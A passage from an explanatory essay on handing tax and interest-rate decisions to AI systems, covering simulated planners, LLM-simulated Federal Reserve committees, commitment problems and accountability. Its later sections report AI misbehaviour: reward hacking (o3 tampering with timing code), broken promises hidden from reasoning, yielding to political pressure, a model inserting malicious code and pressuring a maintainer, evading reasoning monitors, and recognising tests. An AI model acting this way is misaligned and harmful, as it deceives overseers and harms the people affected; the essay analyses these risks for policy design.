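where T′ is the tax on an extra dollar at income z. G is the value society places on an extra dollar for people who earn more than z, relative to an extra dollar for the average person. The number e measures how strongly incomes respond to tax rates, and a is higher when fewer people earn far more than z. If G is 0.2, a is 2 and e is 0.25, the best rate is 62%. Doubling e lowers it to 44%, but so does raising G to 0.6. A new fact about behaviour and a change in values can therefore have the same effect on the tax rate.

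In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) replaced the formula with a neural network, the "planner", that learned tax rates by trial and error. The simulated economy had four or ten workers with different skills, who gathered materials, traded and built houses. Each worker learned to balance after-tax income against effort. The planner set a rate for each income bracket at the start of every tax year, and the simulation shared the revenue equally among the workers. Training was unstable because the workers and the planner were learning at the same time, so the researchers first trained the workers under random taxes.

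The researchers gave the planner one of two objectives: to maximise the workers' wellbeing, with more weight on those with low incomes, or to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. In a simple economy that met Saez's assumptions, the planner set almost the same tax rates as the formula. In a more complicated economy with four workers, it beat the formula by 8% on the first objective and 12% on the second, although the workers had learned ways to reduce their tax bills.

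Zheng and colleagues argue that their method escapes the Lucas critique because the simulated workers adapt to every new tax. But they can adapt only in ways the simulation allows, so they cannot emigrate, hide income or vote. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the planner's advantage depends on the chosen objective and on the absence of those responses. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their results to any real economy, and a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also declines to endorse its learned policies "for actual policymaking".

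Koster, Balaguer and colleagues tested a learned rule on people in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022). In each of ten rounds, four players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them. One player received 10 coins a round, and the others received between 2 and 10. The table shows what three standard rules pay if the richest player contributes 5 of 10 coins and the others each receive 2 coins and contribute both.

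| Rule for dividing the fund | Richest player receives | Each other player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The third rule rewards poorer players for giving what they can, but the richest player gets back only half of what they put in and may stop contributing.

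Koster and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted. Their system then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these imitations, without being told what was fair. The rule it found was close to the third rule, except that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. New players then tried this rule and a rival before voting on which to use for a final round. The learned rule won 66% of the vote against equal shares, 61% against the second rule and 54.5% against the third. When coins were most unequally distributed, it roughly tied with the third. It also won 63% of the vote against people who had practised dividing the fund for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote.

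The researchers also trained a version on simulated players who maximised their own winnings, much like the workers in the AI Economist. When players started with unequal numbers of coins, this version paid mainly the poorer ones. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. Of the two rules, 57% of people preferred the one trained on human behaviour. The two versions did equally well when everyone started with the same number of coins. A rule that works for perfectly rational agents can therefore fail with people, most likely where there is inequality to correct.

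### Language models as tax designers

Karten and colleagues used a language model for both the workers and the planner. They matched the incomes of 100 simulated workers to American census data and gave each worker a written persona, such as an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success. The workers chose how many hours to work. The planner read the results of earlier tax schedules and proposed changes to each bracket. The researchers again set the planner's objective, which was to maximize the sum of the workers' wellbeing after dividing each worker's wellbeing by their income. The wellbeing of someone earning $20,000 therefore counted ten times as much as that of someone earning $200,000.

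The planner flattened the lower brackets and cut the top rate by five percentage points. This raised the simulation's measure of welfare by 93% compared with the actual 2024 federal tax rates. The result is weak evidence about American taxes, because the simulation returns all revenue to workers in equal cash payments, while the real government spends it on things like defence and pensions.

In both of Karten and colleagues' main comparisons, a schedule based on Saez's approach did better than the planner's, although their summary describes the planner as improving on that approach. In the comparison with federal rates, the Saez-based schedule raised welfare by 114%. However, the researchers found these schedules by starting from the planner's own and adjusting it. The language model was evidently good at finding a promising region to search, but conventional methods were better at refining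 the schedule from there.

In another test, the workers elected the planner each year. With three workers, two kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off. This resembles Alesina and Tabellini's model, in which a politician buys two votes out of three. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or sank depending on who won.

### Learning to set interest rates

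Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, looked for a better formula for setting interest rates. They first estimated how inflation and output respond to interest rates, using 80 quarters of American data from 1987 to 2007. A learning system then set rates in this estimated economy and received a score, based on the Federal Reserve's dual mandate, that fell as inflation and output strayed further from their targets. The best simple formulas reduced the central bank's loss by more than 35%, and more flexible ones by more than 43%. All of them beat the Federal Reserve's actual decisions and familiar rules.

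These gains assume that the economy would have responded to a new formula exactly as it did to the old policy. Hinterlang and Tänzer acknowledge that this assumption is open to the Lucas critique. They tested their simple formulas in 11 other economic models, where the formulas generally kept inflation and output steadier than common rules did. This is reassuring about the simple formulas, but they did not run this test on the flexible ones that had scored best.

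More elaborate learning methods do not necessarily find better rules. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, 2025) compared nine learning methods on American data. One of the simplest, which keeps a table of how well each action has worked, came first, but its score varied so widely (−615 ± 310) that the ranking is tentative.

### Imitating the Federal Reserve

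Language models can also play the members of a rate-setting committee. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) simulated the Federal Reserve's July 2025 meeting. The simulated committee chose a rate of 4.42%, within the 4.25–4.50% range that the real committee kept. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) extended the test to 218 meetings since 2000. Twelve copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each received a member's biography and the economic data available at the time. They formed opinions, discussed them and voted on a proposal from the chair. The table gives the average error in basis points.

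| Method | All meetings | Meetings at which the Federal Reserve changed rates |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 12.8 |
| Same opinions combined by a voting formula, without discussion | 7.5 | 13.6 |
| Predicting no change | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| A simple Taylor rule | 39.6 | 35.0 |

The discussion produced agreement but did not make the committee more accurate. Removing parts of the discussion raised dissent by about 40%.

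GPT-4o might have memorized the decisions, since it could state 97% of them without seeing any data. But the average error was only slightly larger for the 22 meetings after its training data ended (9.1 basis points, compared with 8.2 before). Forecasts made before the decisions have been less accurate so far. Kazinnik and Sinclair used an earlier version of the system to predict a cut in April 2026 and a rise in June, but the Federal Reserve held rates both times.

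A system that predicts the Federal Reserve well will also reproduce its mistakes. The simulated committee was scored as fully correct for keeping rates near zero throughout 2021. It would have started raising them in January 2022, two months before the Federal Reserve did, but then it repeatedly called for half-point increases when the real committee chose three-quarters of a point. Nobody knows where its own choices would have led, because every test started from the Federal Reserve's actual rate.

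Other simulated committees have had mixed results. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75% accuracy for meetings in 2023 and 2024, which would be 15 out of 16. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs for Monetary Policy Decision* (2025) reports a score of 0.48 over 60 meetings, where 1 is perfect. The measures differ, but a design that does well over two years may not do well over twenty-five.

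Kazinnik and Sinclair also put their committee under political pressure. When a president secretly controlled the chair and demanded a rate one percentage point lower, the other members outvoted the chair and the rate did not change. When the president made the demand publicly, the committee moved about a tenth of the way towards it, and it did much the same when the president demanded a rise. Appointments mattered far more. In a scenario with high inflation and rising unemployment, the choice of four of the twelve members changed the year-end rate by 1.68 points. Because GPT-4o was only imitating officials, these results are weak evidence about real ones, but they are better evidence that a language model's recommendation can shift in response to a demand that contains no economic information.

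### What central banks use AI for

Central banks mostly use AI to inform decisions. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (2026), by Arce, Klieber and colleagues at the European Central Bank, describes a model that estimates how likely inflation is to be much higher or lower than the bank's experts expect. *Data science in central banking* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, lists economic analysis, statistics, bank supervision and the oversight of payments among the uses of generative AI.

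Central banks' adoption of AI is uneven but growing. In 2025 the BIS reported that many were still at an early stage. In Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report*, economics departments rated AI's impact on their work at three out of five, nearly 50% higher than in 2023. A survey by a working group of ten central banks, reported by NDTV, found that those using AI most were the most cautious about it. One participant said that AI helps them see more, but that decisions must remain with people.

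No rule learned by an AI system is known to have bound people in a real economy. No central bank has announced that an AI system sets its interest rate, and no government appears to have given a trained model the power to set taxes. Governments do let formulas change legally binding numbers automatically. American income tax brackets, for instance, rise with inflation every year, but legislators chose that formula and anyone can check it with a calculator.

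AI's influence as an adviser is harder to measure. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, points out that a system that produces forecasts and scenarios can shape officials' reasoning even if they keep every vote. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, doubt that authorities can keep AI purely advisory. Officials who come to trust and depend on a system may have no real alternative to its advice, especially if it offers them one sensible option and one disastrous one. This prediction is about financial regulators, and central banks' current uses of AI neither confirm nor refute it. A finance ministry could also adopt a model's proposal without telling anyone, so the lack of announcements is better evidence about AI's formal powers than about its influence.

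### How far success in a simulation carries over

Real economies provide much less feedback than simulated ones. In the example economy from earlier sections, the best rule has an average loss of 1.50 and a fixed inflation rate has an average loss of 1.75. If one shock arrives each year, drawn from a normal distribution, annual losses vary so much that an observer looking only at results would need about 380 years of each policy to be reasonably sure which was better. A simulation can apply the same shocks to both policies, so it needs only about 30 years of each, which it can run in seconds. A real central bank can't rerun the same years under a different policy, and the economy may change long before the bank has enough data to compare the two.

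Crises make learning harder still. Danielsson and Uthemann cite data showing that a typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, and each crisis is different. They consider AI most suitable where data are plentiful, rules and objectives are clear and stable, and mistakes do little harm. Routine forecasting largely meets these conditions, but managing a global crisis meets none of them. They also expect AI to predict people's responses well when its training data include similar policy changes, but not when a policy is new. This seriously limits a tax planner whose main attraction is finding tax schedules nobody has tried.

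More capable models will not remove this limitation by themselves, though they should do better than the ones in these experiments. Karten and colleagues used a small model with eight billion parameters, and GPT-4o is well behind the best models of late 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that public models could complete some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, though those tasks had answers that METR could check.

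Results on open-ended work are less consistent. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 chose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts did. But when the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, they achieved 15% and 2% of the human method's gain, and their write-ups overstated what they had done (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

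Given an objective and a model of the economy, anyone can check whether one tax schedule scores higher than another. A finance ministry could reasonably delegate the search for a higher-scoring schedule to an AI system today. A central bank could delegate the search for an interest-rate formula, or inflation forecasts that it later compares with actual inflation. It is much harder to check whether the model describes how people will behave under a new rule, or whether a crisis has made it useless. None of these experiments tested an AI system's ability to make those judgments in a real economy.

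## Commitment and incentives when the agent is an AI system

Even with perfect forecasts and no interests of its own, an AI system that chose the best policy for society afresh each year would have the same inflation bias as a benevolent government. In the example economy from earlier sections, inflation would average 3% and the loss would be 2.00, compared with 1.50 under the best rule. The bias comes from the freedom to choose again once wages are set, so making the system more capable would not remove it.

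The bias can also arise through financial markets. In the model from *Risk Capacity and Optimal Monetary Policy* (2026), surprise inflation shifts wealth towards people who borrow to hold risky assets, which lowers the extra return that investors demand for taking risks. A planner that chooses policy afresh at each date has an incentive to create such surprises. Households expect this and change their portfolios, so expected inflation and the extra return on risky assets are both higher than if the planner had committed to a policy in advance.

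Experiments with AI tax planners provide little evidence about this problem because their design largely excludes it. The planner that Karten and colleagues built sets its tax schedule first, and the workers then respond. Their skills never change and they adjust their hours at once, so nobody spends years on training or builds a factory that the planner could exploit with a later tax.

### Do language models keep their promises?

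*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models' commitments more directly, using six simple games. In one, five diners split a bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive meal, but all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. The researchers assigned public promises to nine models, then let them choose their actions privately. The models broke the promises in 56.6% of scenarios, and most models usually did so without acknowledging it in their reasoning.

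This is roughly what the theory predicts. Each game lasted one round and breaking a promise carried no penalty, so a model that maximised its own payoff had no reason to keep a promise once keeping it would lower that payoff. The models also had not chosen the promises themselves.

In a second study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models made their own promises and played ten rounds, seeing the results of each. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every promise in the first round of the dinner game, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% in every round. Repetition can therefore encourage a model to keep its promises, as reputation does in Barro and Gordon's theory, but not reliably.

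The type of game mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises in the dinner game and 15.3% in a game that rewarded matching the group's lowest effort. Some broken promises were harmless. Llama-4-Maverick usually promised to order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the whole table better off. None of these games involved inflation, but the results suggest that a model that keeps its promises in one setting may not keep them in another.

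### Putting the rule in code

Commitment would be more secure if the system had no choice to make. A central bank could publish a fixed procedure that responds to shocks as the best rule does, and have a computer apply it. Unlike with a governor, anyone could run a copy of the procedure to see how it would respond to an oil shock.

*Digital Delegation Doctrine* (Solowey, 2019) proposes automating monetary policy through a central bank digital currency, which citizens would hold in accounts at the central bank. Software could change the interest rate on these accounts, or pay new money into them, when measures such as inflation crossed set thresholds. Congress could hire programmers and write the rule itself. The officials who ran the system would then have little discretion, so it would matter less who could dismiss them.

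The proposal builds on a 1928 Supreme Court case. Congress had told the president to adjust tariffs to equal the difference between American and foreign production costs, and the Court allowed this because the law contained an "intelligible principle". Solowey compares that standard to the computer scientist Donald Knuth's definition of an algorithm, which requires every step to be unambiguous and simple enough to do, in principle, with pencil and paper.

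Taylor's rule easily passes Knuth's test. A neural network also consists of simple arithmetic, but it may have billions of steps, and nobody can tell from reading them what interest rate will result. Outsiders can therefore test a published model on the cases they think of, but they can't see what it would do in all the others.

A fixed formula also leaves room for discretion in its inputs. If a government persuaded its statisticians that output was two percentage points below its natural level, rather than at it, Taylor's rule would cut the interest rate by one percentage point without any change to the code. Solowey acknowledges that whoever translates the policy from English into software can also depart from it. An economist who can't read code may not notice the difference.

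### Who can retrain the system?

McCallum's objection to inflation contracts also applies to AI systems, because a legislature that can write the system's code can also rewrite it. Whoever controls the model faces the temptation to break the policy commitment.

The example economy shows how much a risk of replacement matters. Suppose the published rule is the best rule, but there is a chance p that the government will replace it, after wages are set, with a version that re-optimises. The public then expects inflation of

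πe = π* + pλk / [1 + λ(1 − p)].

| Chance of replacement | Inflation the public expects | Output if the rule survives and there are no shocks | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | At its natural level | 1.50 |
| 10% | 2.07% | 0.07 below | 1.53 |
| 25% | 2.18% | 0.18 below | 1.59 |
| 50% | 2.40% | 0.40 below | 1.70 |
| 100% | 3.00% | The rule never survives | 2.00 |

The third column shows that public doubt worsens outcomes even in years when the government leaves the code alone. But the code doesn't have to be impossible to change, because reducing the chance of replacement from certainty to one half achieves a gain of 0.30 out of a possible 0.50.

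Schaumburg and Tambalotti's *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (2003) reached a similar conclusion with a more realistic model. In each period there is a known chance that a new central banker will take over, abandon the old promises and make new ones. They found that most of the gains from commitment come at fairly low levels of credibility. Their central bank has no average inflation bias, so these gains come entirely from handling shocks better.

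They assume that the public knows the chance of a change, but a real public would have to guess it from the law and from politicians' behaviour. Requiring every new version of the system to be public for a year before it took effect would help, as a compulsory delay does with changes to a central bank's law. But a faulty system would also stay in charge for that year.

An emergency exception might limit that damage. As Schaumburg and Tambalotti note, Robert Flood and Peter Isard showed in 1988 that a simple rule can work better if policymakers may abandon it after very large shocks. Somebody would have to decide which shocks were large enough, and a government that wanted looser policy would have a reason to claim that one was.

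### What Bitcoin's fixed schedule shows

Bitcoin is the best-known case of a money rule that runs as code. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) explains that Bitcoin's software halves the rate at which it issues new coins about every four years and will never create more than 21 million. The schedule has stayed in place through four halvings, in 2012, 2016, 2020 and 2024, although many holders and producers of bitcoins would have gained from changing it at some point.

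Bitcoin's issuance schedule is an impressive commitment but a poor monetary policy. Like Friedman's rule, it doesn't respond to changes in how much money people want to hold, so those changes move the price instead. In 2022 a bitcoin lost more than 60% of its value in dollars while the software kept issuing coins at the same pace. The example economy's fixed inflation rule is much milder, since it at least keeps prices predictable.

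Bitcoin's commitment to its schedule for issuing coins depends on both its code and the thousands of independently owned computers that run it. These computers check each new batch of transactions and reject any that break the rules, so no single owner can change the schedule. Users can still change a cryptocurrency's rules by adopting new software, as users of Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency, did in 2017, 2019 and 2022 to reduce the issue of coins. A central bank's AI system would have an owner, who could still replace the system even if it used a copy of Bitcoin's software.

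### Writing the penalty into the objective

Walsh's inflation contract suits an AI system better than it ever suited a governor. With no salary to adjust and no consent to obtain, a programmer can simply add the penalty to the expression that the system minimises:

½[(π − 2)² + 0.5(x − x*)²] + π.

In the example economy, this would work just as the contract does in theory. The programmer could instead set the output goal at the natural level, which would remove the temptation to inflate. McCallum hoped central bankers would achieve the same result through self-restraint.

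Researchers already write mandates in this way. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the objective in Hinterlang and Tänzer's experiment also allowed for a central bank that considers missing a target in one direction worse than missing it in the other. A later system by Khundadze and Semmler controls inflation, output and debt in a simulated eurozone divided into north and south. Somebody has to choose a weight for each extra goal.

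Alesina and Tabellini explain that governments do not simply write such contracts for officials because public policy has many goals, and it is often hard to measure how well an official has met them. If a society could write a complete contract, they point out, an official would always be better than a politician, and the choice between them would be "utterly uninteresting". Writing an AI system's objective in code solves the problem of getting the agent to accept it, but the objective is still not a complete contract, because the goals are no easier to measure.

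The ideal size of the inflation penalty changes with the economy. Persson and Tabellini add that the weight society puts on output may change too, which one could treat as a "political shock". A programmer can write any number of conditions into code, but that doesn't help them find out what the natural level of output is today, or whether voters have become more worried about unemployment.

### When a good score is not a good policy

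If an objective leaves something out, training may teach a system to exploit the gap. For example, a system that controlled sales taxes as well as interest rates could meet an inflation target by cutting a tax whenever prices rose too fast. Measured inflation would fall for a year, but its cause would remain and the government would lose revenue. New Zealand's contract made an exception for indirect taxes, but the people who write an objective can't foresee every exception it will need.

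AI systems sometimes exploit gaps between the target they are given and the result people want. The evaluator METR reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make programs run faster, had sometimes tampered with the code that timed them. A system that could only set an interest rate would have fewer ways to cheat than one that can edit files, so the risk grows with the number of policy instruments a government delegates.

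Holmström and Milgrom's model, described earlier, suggests why officials are less prone to this. They do some unmeasured work because they care about it, while someone who cared only about the reward would do none. A system trained from scratch on a numerical score is in that position. Language models may be somewhat better, because they learn from human writing what people usually mean by an instruction, but a government would struggle to know how far to rely on this.

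Even an accurate measure can mislead if it covers too short a period. In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) connected a language model to six simulated economies of the kind that central banks use. They first scored some hand-picked policies by how far each policy left variables such as inflation and output from their targets over a short horizon.

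| Situation and policy | Loss without the policy | Loss with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Recession, small rate cut | 216 | 219 |
| Recession, large rate cut | 216 | 248 |
| High inflation and weak output, large rate rise | 369 | 378 |
| Jump in firms' costs, rate rise | 2,664 | 2,996 |

All four policies are plausible responses, but each made the score worse. A small rate rise slightly improved the score when inflation was high and output weak, but only if the score's weights favoured low inflation. Dubey and colleagues warn that a system trained on such a score may learn to do nothing, because it never gets far enough to discover a policy with delayed benefits.

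The study did not show that these policies would have produced better outcomes over a longer period, so its results are a warning about objectives, not evidence that a trained system failed. The warning still matters for monetary policy, because a system scored on one year's results would learn to favor short-term gains, as a politician facing an election does. The remedy is to score it over several years, but the result then depends more on the accuracy of the simulated economy.

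### What replaces a career?

Contracts for central bankers can be crude because officials also care about their reputations, even when they no longer want another job. Alesina and Tabellini note that after he retired, Alan Greenspan surely still cared about how people judged his record.

In Alesina and Tabellini's model, career concerns make officials work hard. An AI system doesn't need that incentive, since it has no leisure to give up. But officials' concern for their reputation also discourages misconduct that no contract mentions and gives them a reason to resist improper pressure, and an AI system would need a substitute for both effects.

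The simulated Federal Reserve committee, which moved slightly towards a president's public demand, shows the second gap. Kazinnik and Sinclair found that rewording the demand made little difference. Outcomes also varied less between runs when the demand was made, which suggests that the members converged on the number the president wanted. Human officials might also give way, but a real committee may include someone whose pride or reputation depends on refusing. The simulated members were twelve copies of one model, so they were likely to share its weaknesses.

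The threat of dismissal doesn't carry over easily to AI systems either. It works on a governor who wants to keep the job. Replacing an AI system stops a bad policy, but the prospect of replacement doesn't affect the system's earlier decisions unless its training has made it try to avoid being replaced. A developer could train it that way, but it is safer not to, because such a system would have a reason to hide its errors and obstruct anyone trying to correct them.

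Testing is a better substitute for reputation. A government can run a copy of the system through thousands of simulated recessions before giving it any power, and can retrain it when it does badly. No central bank governor takes office with such a long record. However, the test results are only as reliable as the simulation, and an official's reputation still matters in situations that nobody thought to test.

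A bad policy does the most harm to people who lose their jobs or savings, whoever sets it. Only people and organisations can lose pay, office or reputation for causing that harm, which for an AI system would mean the officials who approved it, the agency that ran it and the company that supplied it. Punishing officials for results they could not foresee or change would be like firing a central bank governor for an oil shock. It would be more useful to hold them responsible for what they controlled, such as the choice of objective, the tests they required and the decision to keep using the system.

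### The developer's own interests

The central bank models in earlier sections have a government, a bank and a public. Delegating to an AI system adds a developer, which trains the system and may keep the ability to change it. A private developer wants to sell new versions, protect its trade secrets and please its other customers, who may include banks that profit from particular interest rates. Its staff might also be able to predict the next decision by running the system early, and that prediction would be valuable to bond traders.

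Solowey raises a small version of this problem, which concerns the programmer who translates policy into code. That programmer works for the central bank or Congress, and the code is a formula that a second programmer can check. By contrast, an AI developer's employees answer to the developer, and nobody can confirm by reading a trained model that it contains no hidden preference.

An update can do harm even if the developer has no bad intentions. Suppose a new version sets inflation slightly too high or too low, with neither error more likely, and the public can't tell which. Expected inflation stays the same, but society's average loss rises by ½(1 + λ)v, where v is the variance of the error. If the typical error is half a percentage point, the loss in the example economy rises by about 0.19, which is more than a third of the gain from commitment.

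The choice of developer may also affect how well others understand the central bank. When Shi and colleagues mixed models from different companies in their ten-round games, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as empty talk. These misunderstandings produced winners and losers from the first round and persisted through all ten. If firms and investors used different models to interpret a central bank's promises, they might form different expectations from the same announcement.

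A government could try to align the developer's interests with its own by reducing the developer's fee as inflation rises, as Walsh's contract does with a central bank governor's pay. This might work better on companies, which respond to money more predictably than governors do. But a company could offset the penalty by buying assets that gain value when inflation rises. The government would have to ban such trades and monitor for them, much as it would have to monitor for secret rewards to a governor.

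A simpler option would be to buy the system outright, run it on the central bank's own computers and bar the developer from changing it. This would prevent unannounced updates and keep the next interest rate secret, but it would not reveal any existing bias. The frozen system would also become outdated. If the natural interest rate fell, as it did after 2008, the bank would need a new version, and perhaps only the original developer could supply one quickly. A government in a recession would have little leverage to negotiate the price or insist on full testing. The government would therefore have to secure the training data, the code and staff able to use them before giving the system control of interest rates.

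## Mandate, accountability and legitimacy when the agent is an AI system

A government that owns its AI system can replace it if it is faulty, but only if somebody notices the fault. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that the usual safeguards on unelected experts depend on overseers who can judge the experts' work. Rost uses the central bank as a model of accountability under unequal expertise. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than the legislators who question them, but the gap is small enough that the legislators can still tell a good answer from a bad one.

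### Three checks that can fail together

Following Bovens, Rost divides accountability into openness, answerability and sanctions. A central bank publishes its minutes, its leaders testify before legislators, and politicians can decline to reappoint them. One of these checks can be weak while the others work. Before 1993, for example, the Federal Reserve revealed little about its meetings, but its chairman still had to testify and the president could choose a successor.

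Each check nevertheless needs outsiders who can evaluate what the agent does. If an AI system were far more capable than all of them, they could not assess the reasoning they read, recognise when it evaded their questions, or tell when it deserved a sanction, so all three checks would fail together. Rost calls the missing condition "cognitive comparability", a rough equality of mental ability between those who govern and those they govern.

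An obvious objection is that a vastly superior machine is bound to fail these standards, because Rost takes them from democratic theory, which assumes that people govern people. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results when applied to real institutions. Central banks largely meet the standard for accountability, while a commercial program that predicts reoffending partly fails the one for legitimacy. This shows that the standards can be used to distinguish between institutions, but not that any very capable AI system could meet them.

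### What a visible target reveals

Monetary policy is well suited to an AI system because anyone can look up the inflation rate. In the example economy from earlier sections, the best rule keeps inflation at 2% on average, and luck typically moves a four-year average by only about 0.3 percentage points. A system that still had the inflation bias would average 3%, and voters would notice within a few years, even if they understood nothing about how the system worked. Rost accepts the general point and suggests limiting such systems to areas where people can judge them by results.

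Legislators can learn much less from inflation about whether the system is following its mandate. Suppose it keeps its promises but gives output half the weight that society does, 0.25 instead of 0.5. Inflation still averages 2%, and its typical deviation from that average falls from 0.58 points to 0.35. But after an oil shock of 1.5, output drops by 1.2 instead of 1. Legislators who looked only at inflation would prefer this system to one that followed its mandate. To catch the error, they would need economists who could estimate the shock and work out how the system should have responded.

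Rost's argument is therefore too strong for gross failures in a narrow monetary task, but it holds for subtler failures and is stronger still for taxes. A new tax schedule brings in revenue within a year, but its effects on training and investment may take a decade to appear, and people disagree about which effects are good. Overseers need a measure of success, and they also have to decide whether it captures what people value. Rost warns that a system much more capable than its overseers may be the only one able to decide that.

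A tax schedule has the advantage that people can read it. If a model searches through millions of schedules and proposes one with seven brackets, a parliament can debate the brackets and rival economists can test them without following the search. This advantage disappears if the model itself calculates each household's bill.

### Who chooses the numbers?

Unlike a committee, a program needs a number for the trade-off between inflation and output. In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) think this would make legislators clearer about what they want. American courts have upheld laws that told agencies only to act in the "public interest", but a Congress that authorised a learning algorithm would presumably know it had to supply a precise goal.

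However, many political choices could end up in technical details that legislators never see. Suppose that Congress sets the weight on output at 0.5, and a programmer decides to measure unemployment instead because the figures come out sooner. If each extra point of unemployment goes with a two-point fall in output, then

0.5 × (output gap)² = 0.5 × (2 × unemployment gap)² = 2 × (unemployment gap)².

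The weight should therefore rise to 2. A programmer who leaves it at 0.5 cuts the importance of jobs by three quarters. After an oil shock of 1.5, the system would let output fall by 1.33 instead of 1, even though the number in the law had not changed.

Even simple instructions can hide choices of this kind. Solowey suggests that an economist could define a suitable list of production costs to compare under the tariff law in the 1928 Supreme Court case. But whoever decides whether rent or transport belongs on the list also decides which importers pay more. Solowey concedes that programmers almost certainly could not translate values such as fairness into code, and might replace them with a poor numerical substitute.

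Some goals are also hard to state before they are needed. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that regulators can describe financial stability in advance only in very abstract terms, such as preventing the failure of the most important banks. How far to go in saving a bank depends on facts and interests that become visible during the crisis.

Requiring numbers therefore makes political choices more open only if politicians choose the numbers and understand what they imply. For monetary policy, a legislature could vote on outcomes instead of weights. It might decide to let inflation rise by half a point and output fall by one point after a certain oil shock. In the example economy, the weight on output is the first number divided by the second, so a programmer would have nothing left to choose. Taxes affect too many groups in too many ways for a legislature to specify every outcome.

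### Do a model's reasons explain its decisions?

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and a central bank could publish this text much as it publishes minutes. The text would be more detailed than any committee's minutes, but it would help only if it accurately described how the model reached its decision.

Several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models before their release. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

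One change is that models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model with this ability could probably weigh inflation against jobs without leaving a record. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models omit things in ordinary use.

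An incident during AISI's own testing gives more direct evidence. In July 2026, in what was supposed to be a contained cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into real software. AISI (2026) reports that the model created fake accounts to pressure the software's maintainer but caused no harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

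That mismatch between answers and actions would be a serious problem for a hearing. A legislator could ask the system whether it would cut interest rates to help a president before an election, receive a perfect answer, and learn little about what it would do. Human officials mislead legislators too, but legislators have long experience of how people do it. The hacking tests may exaggerate the problem, since choosing an interest rate gives a model fewer opportunities to misbehave. A published formula avoids the problem, because anyone can calculate its result.

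Monitoring can fail when an AI system's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, as Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*. This applies to interest rate decisions, because a rate of 3.75% looks the same whether the system chose it to control inflation or to please a president.

Legislators would learn more by questioning the officials who run the system and asking them to rerun it. If the system's stated reason for holding the interest rate was high unemployment, officials could enter a lower unemployment figure and see whether the decision changed. Nobody can rerun a governor's decision. But each rerun tests only one reason in one situation, and the system's decision may depend on combinations of inputs that nobody thinks to test.

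### A trial period that the system can recognise

A cautious government would probably start with a trial in which the system recommended interest rates for several years while a committee continued to set them. The trial would be informative only if the system behaved the same way once it had the power to set rates itself.

A model that recognises a test may give the answers that evaluators expect. In one AISI evaluation, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognise tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

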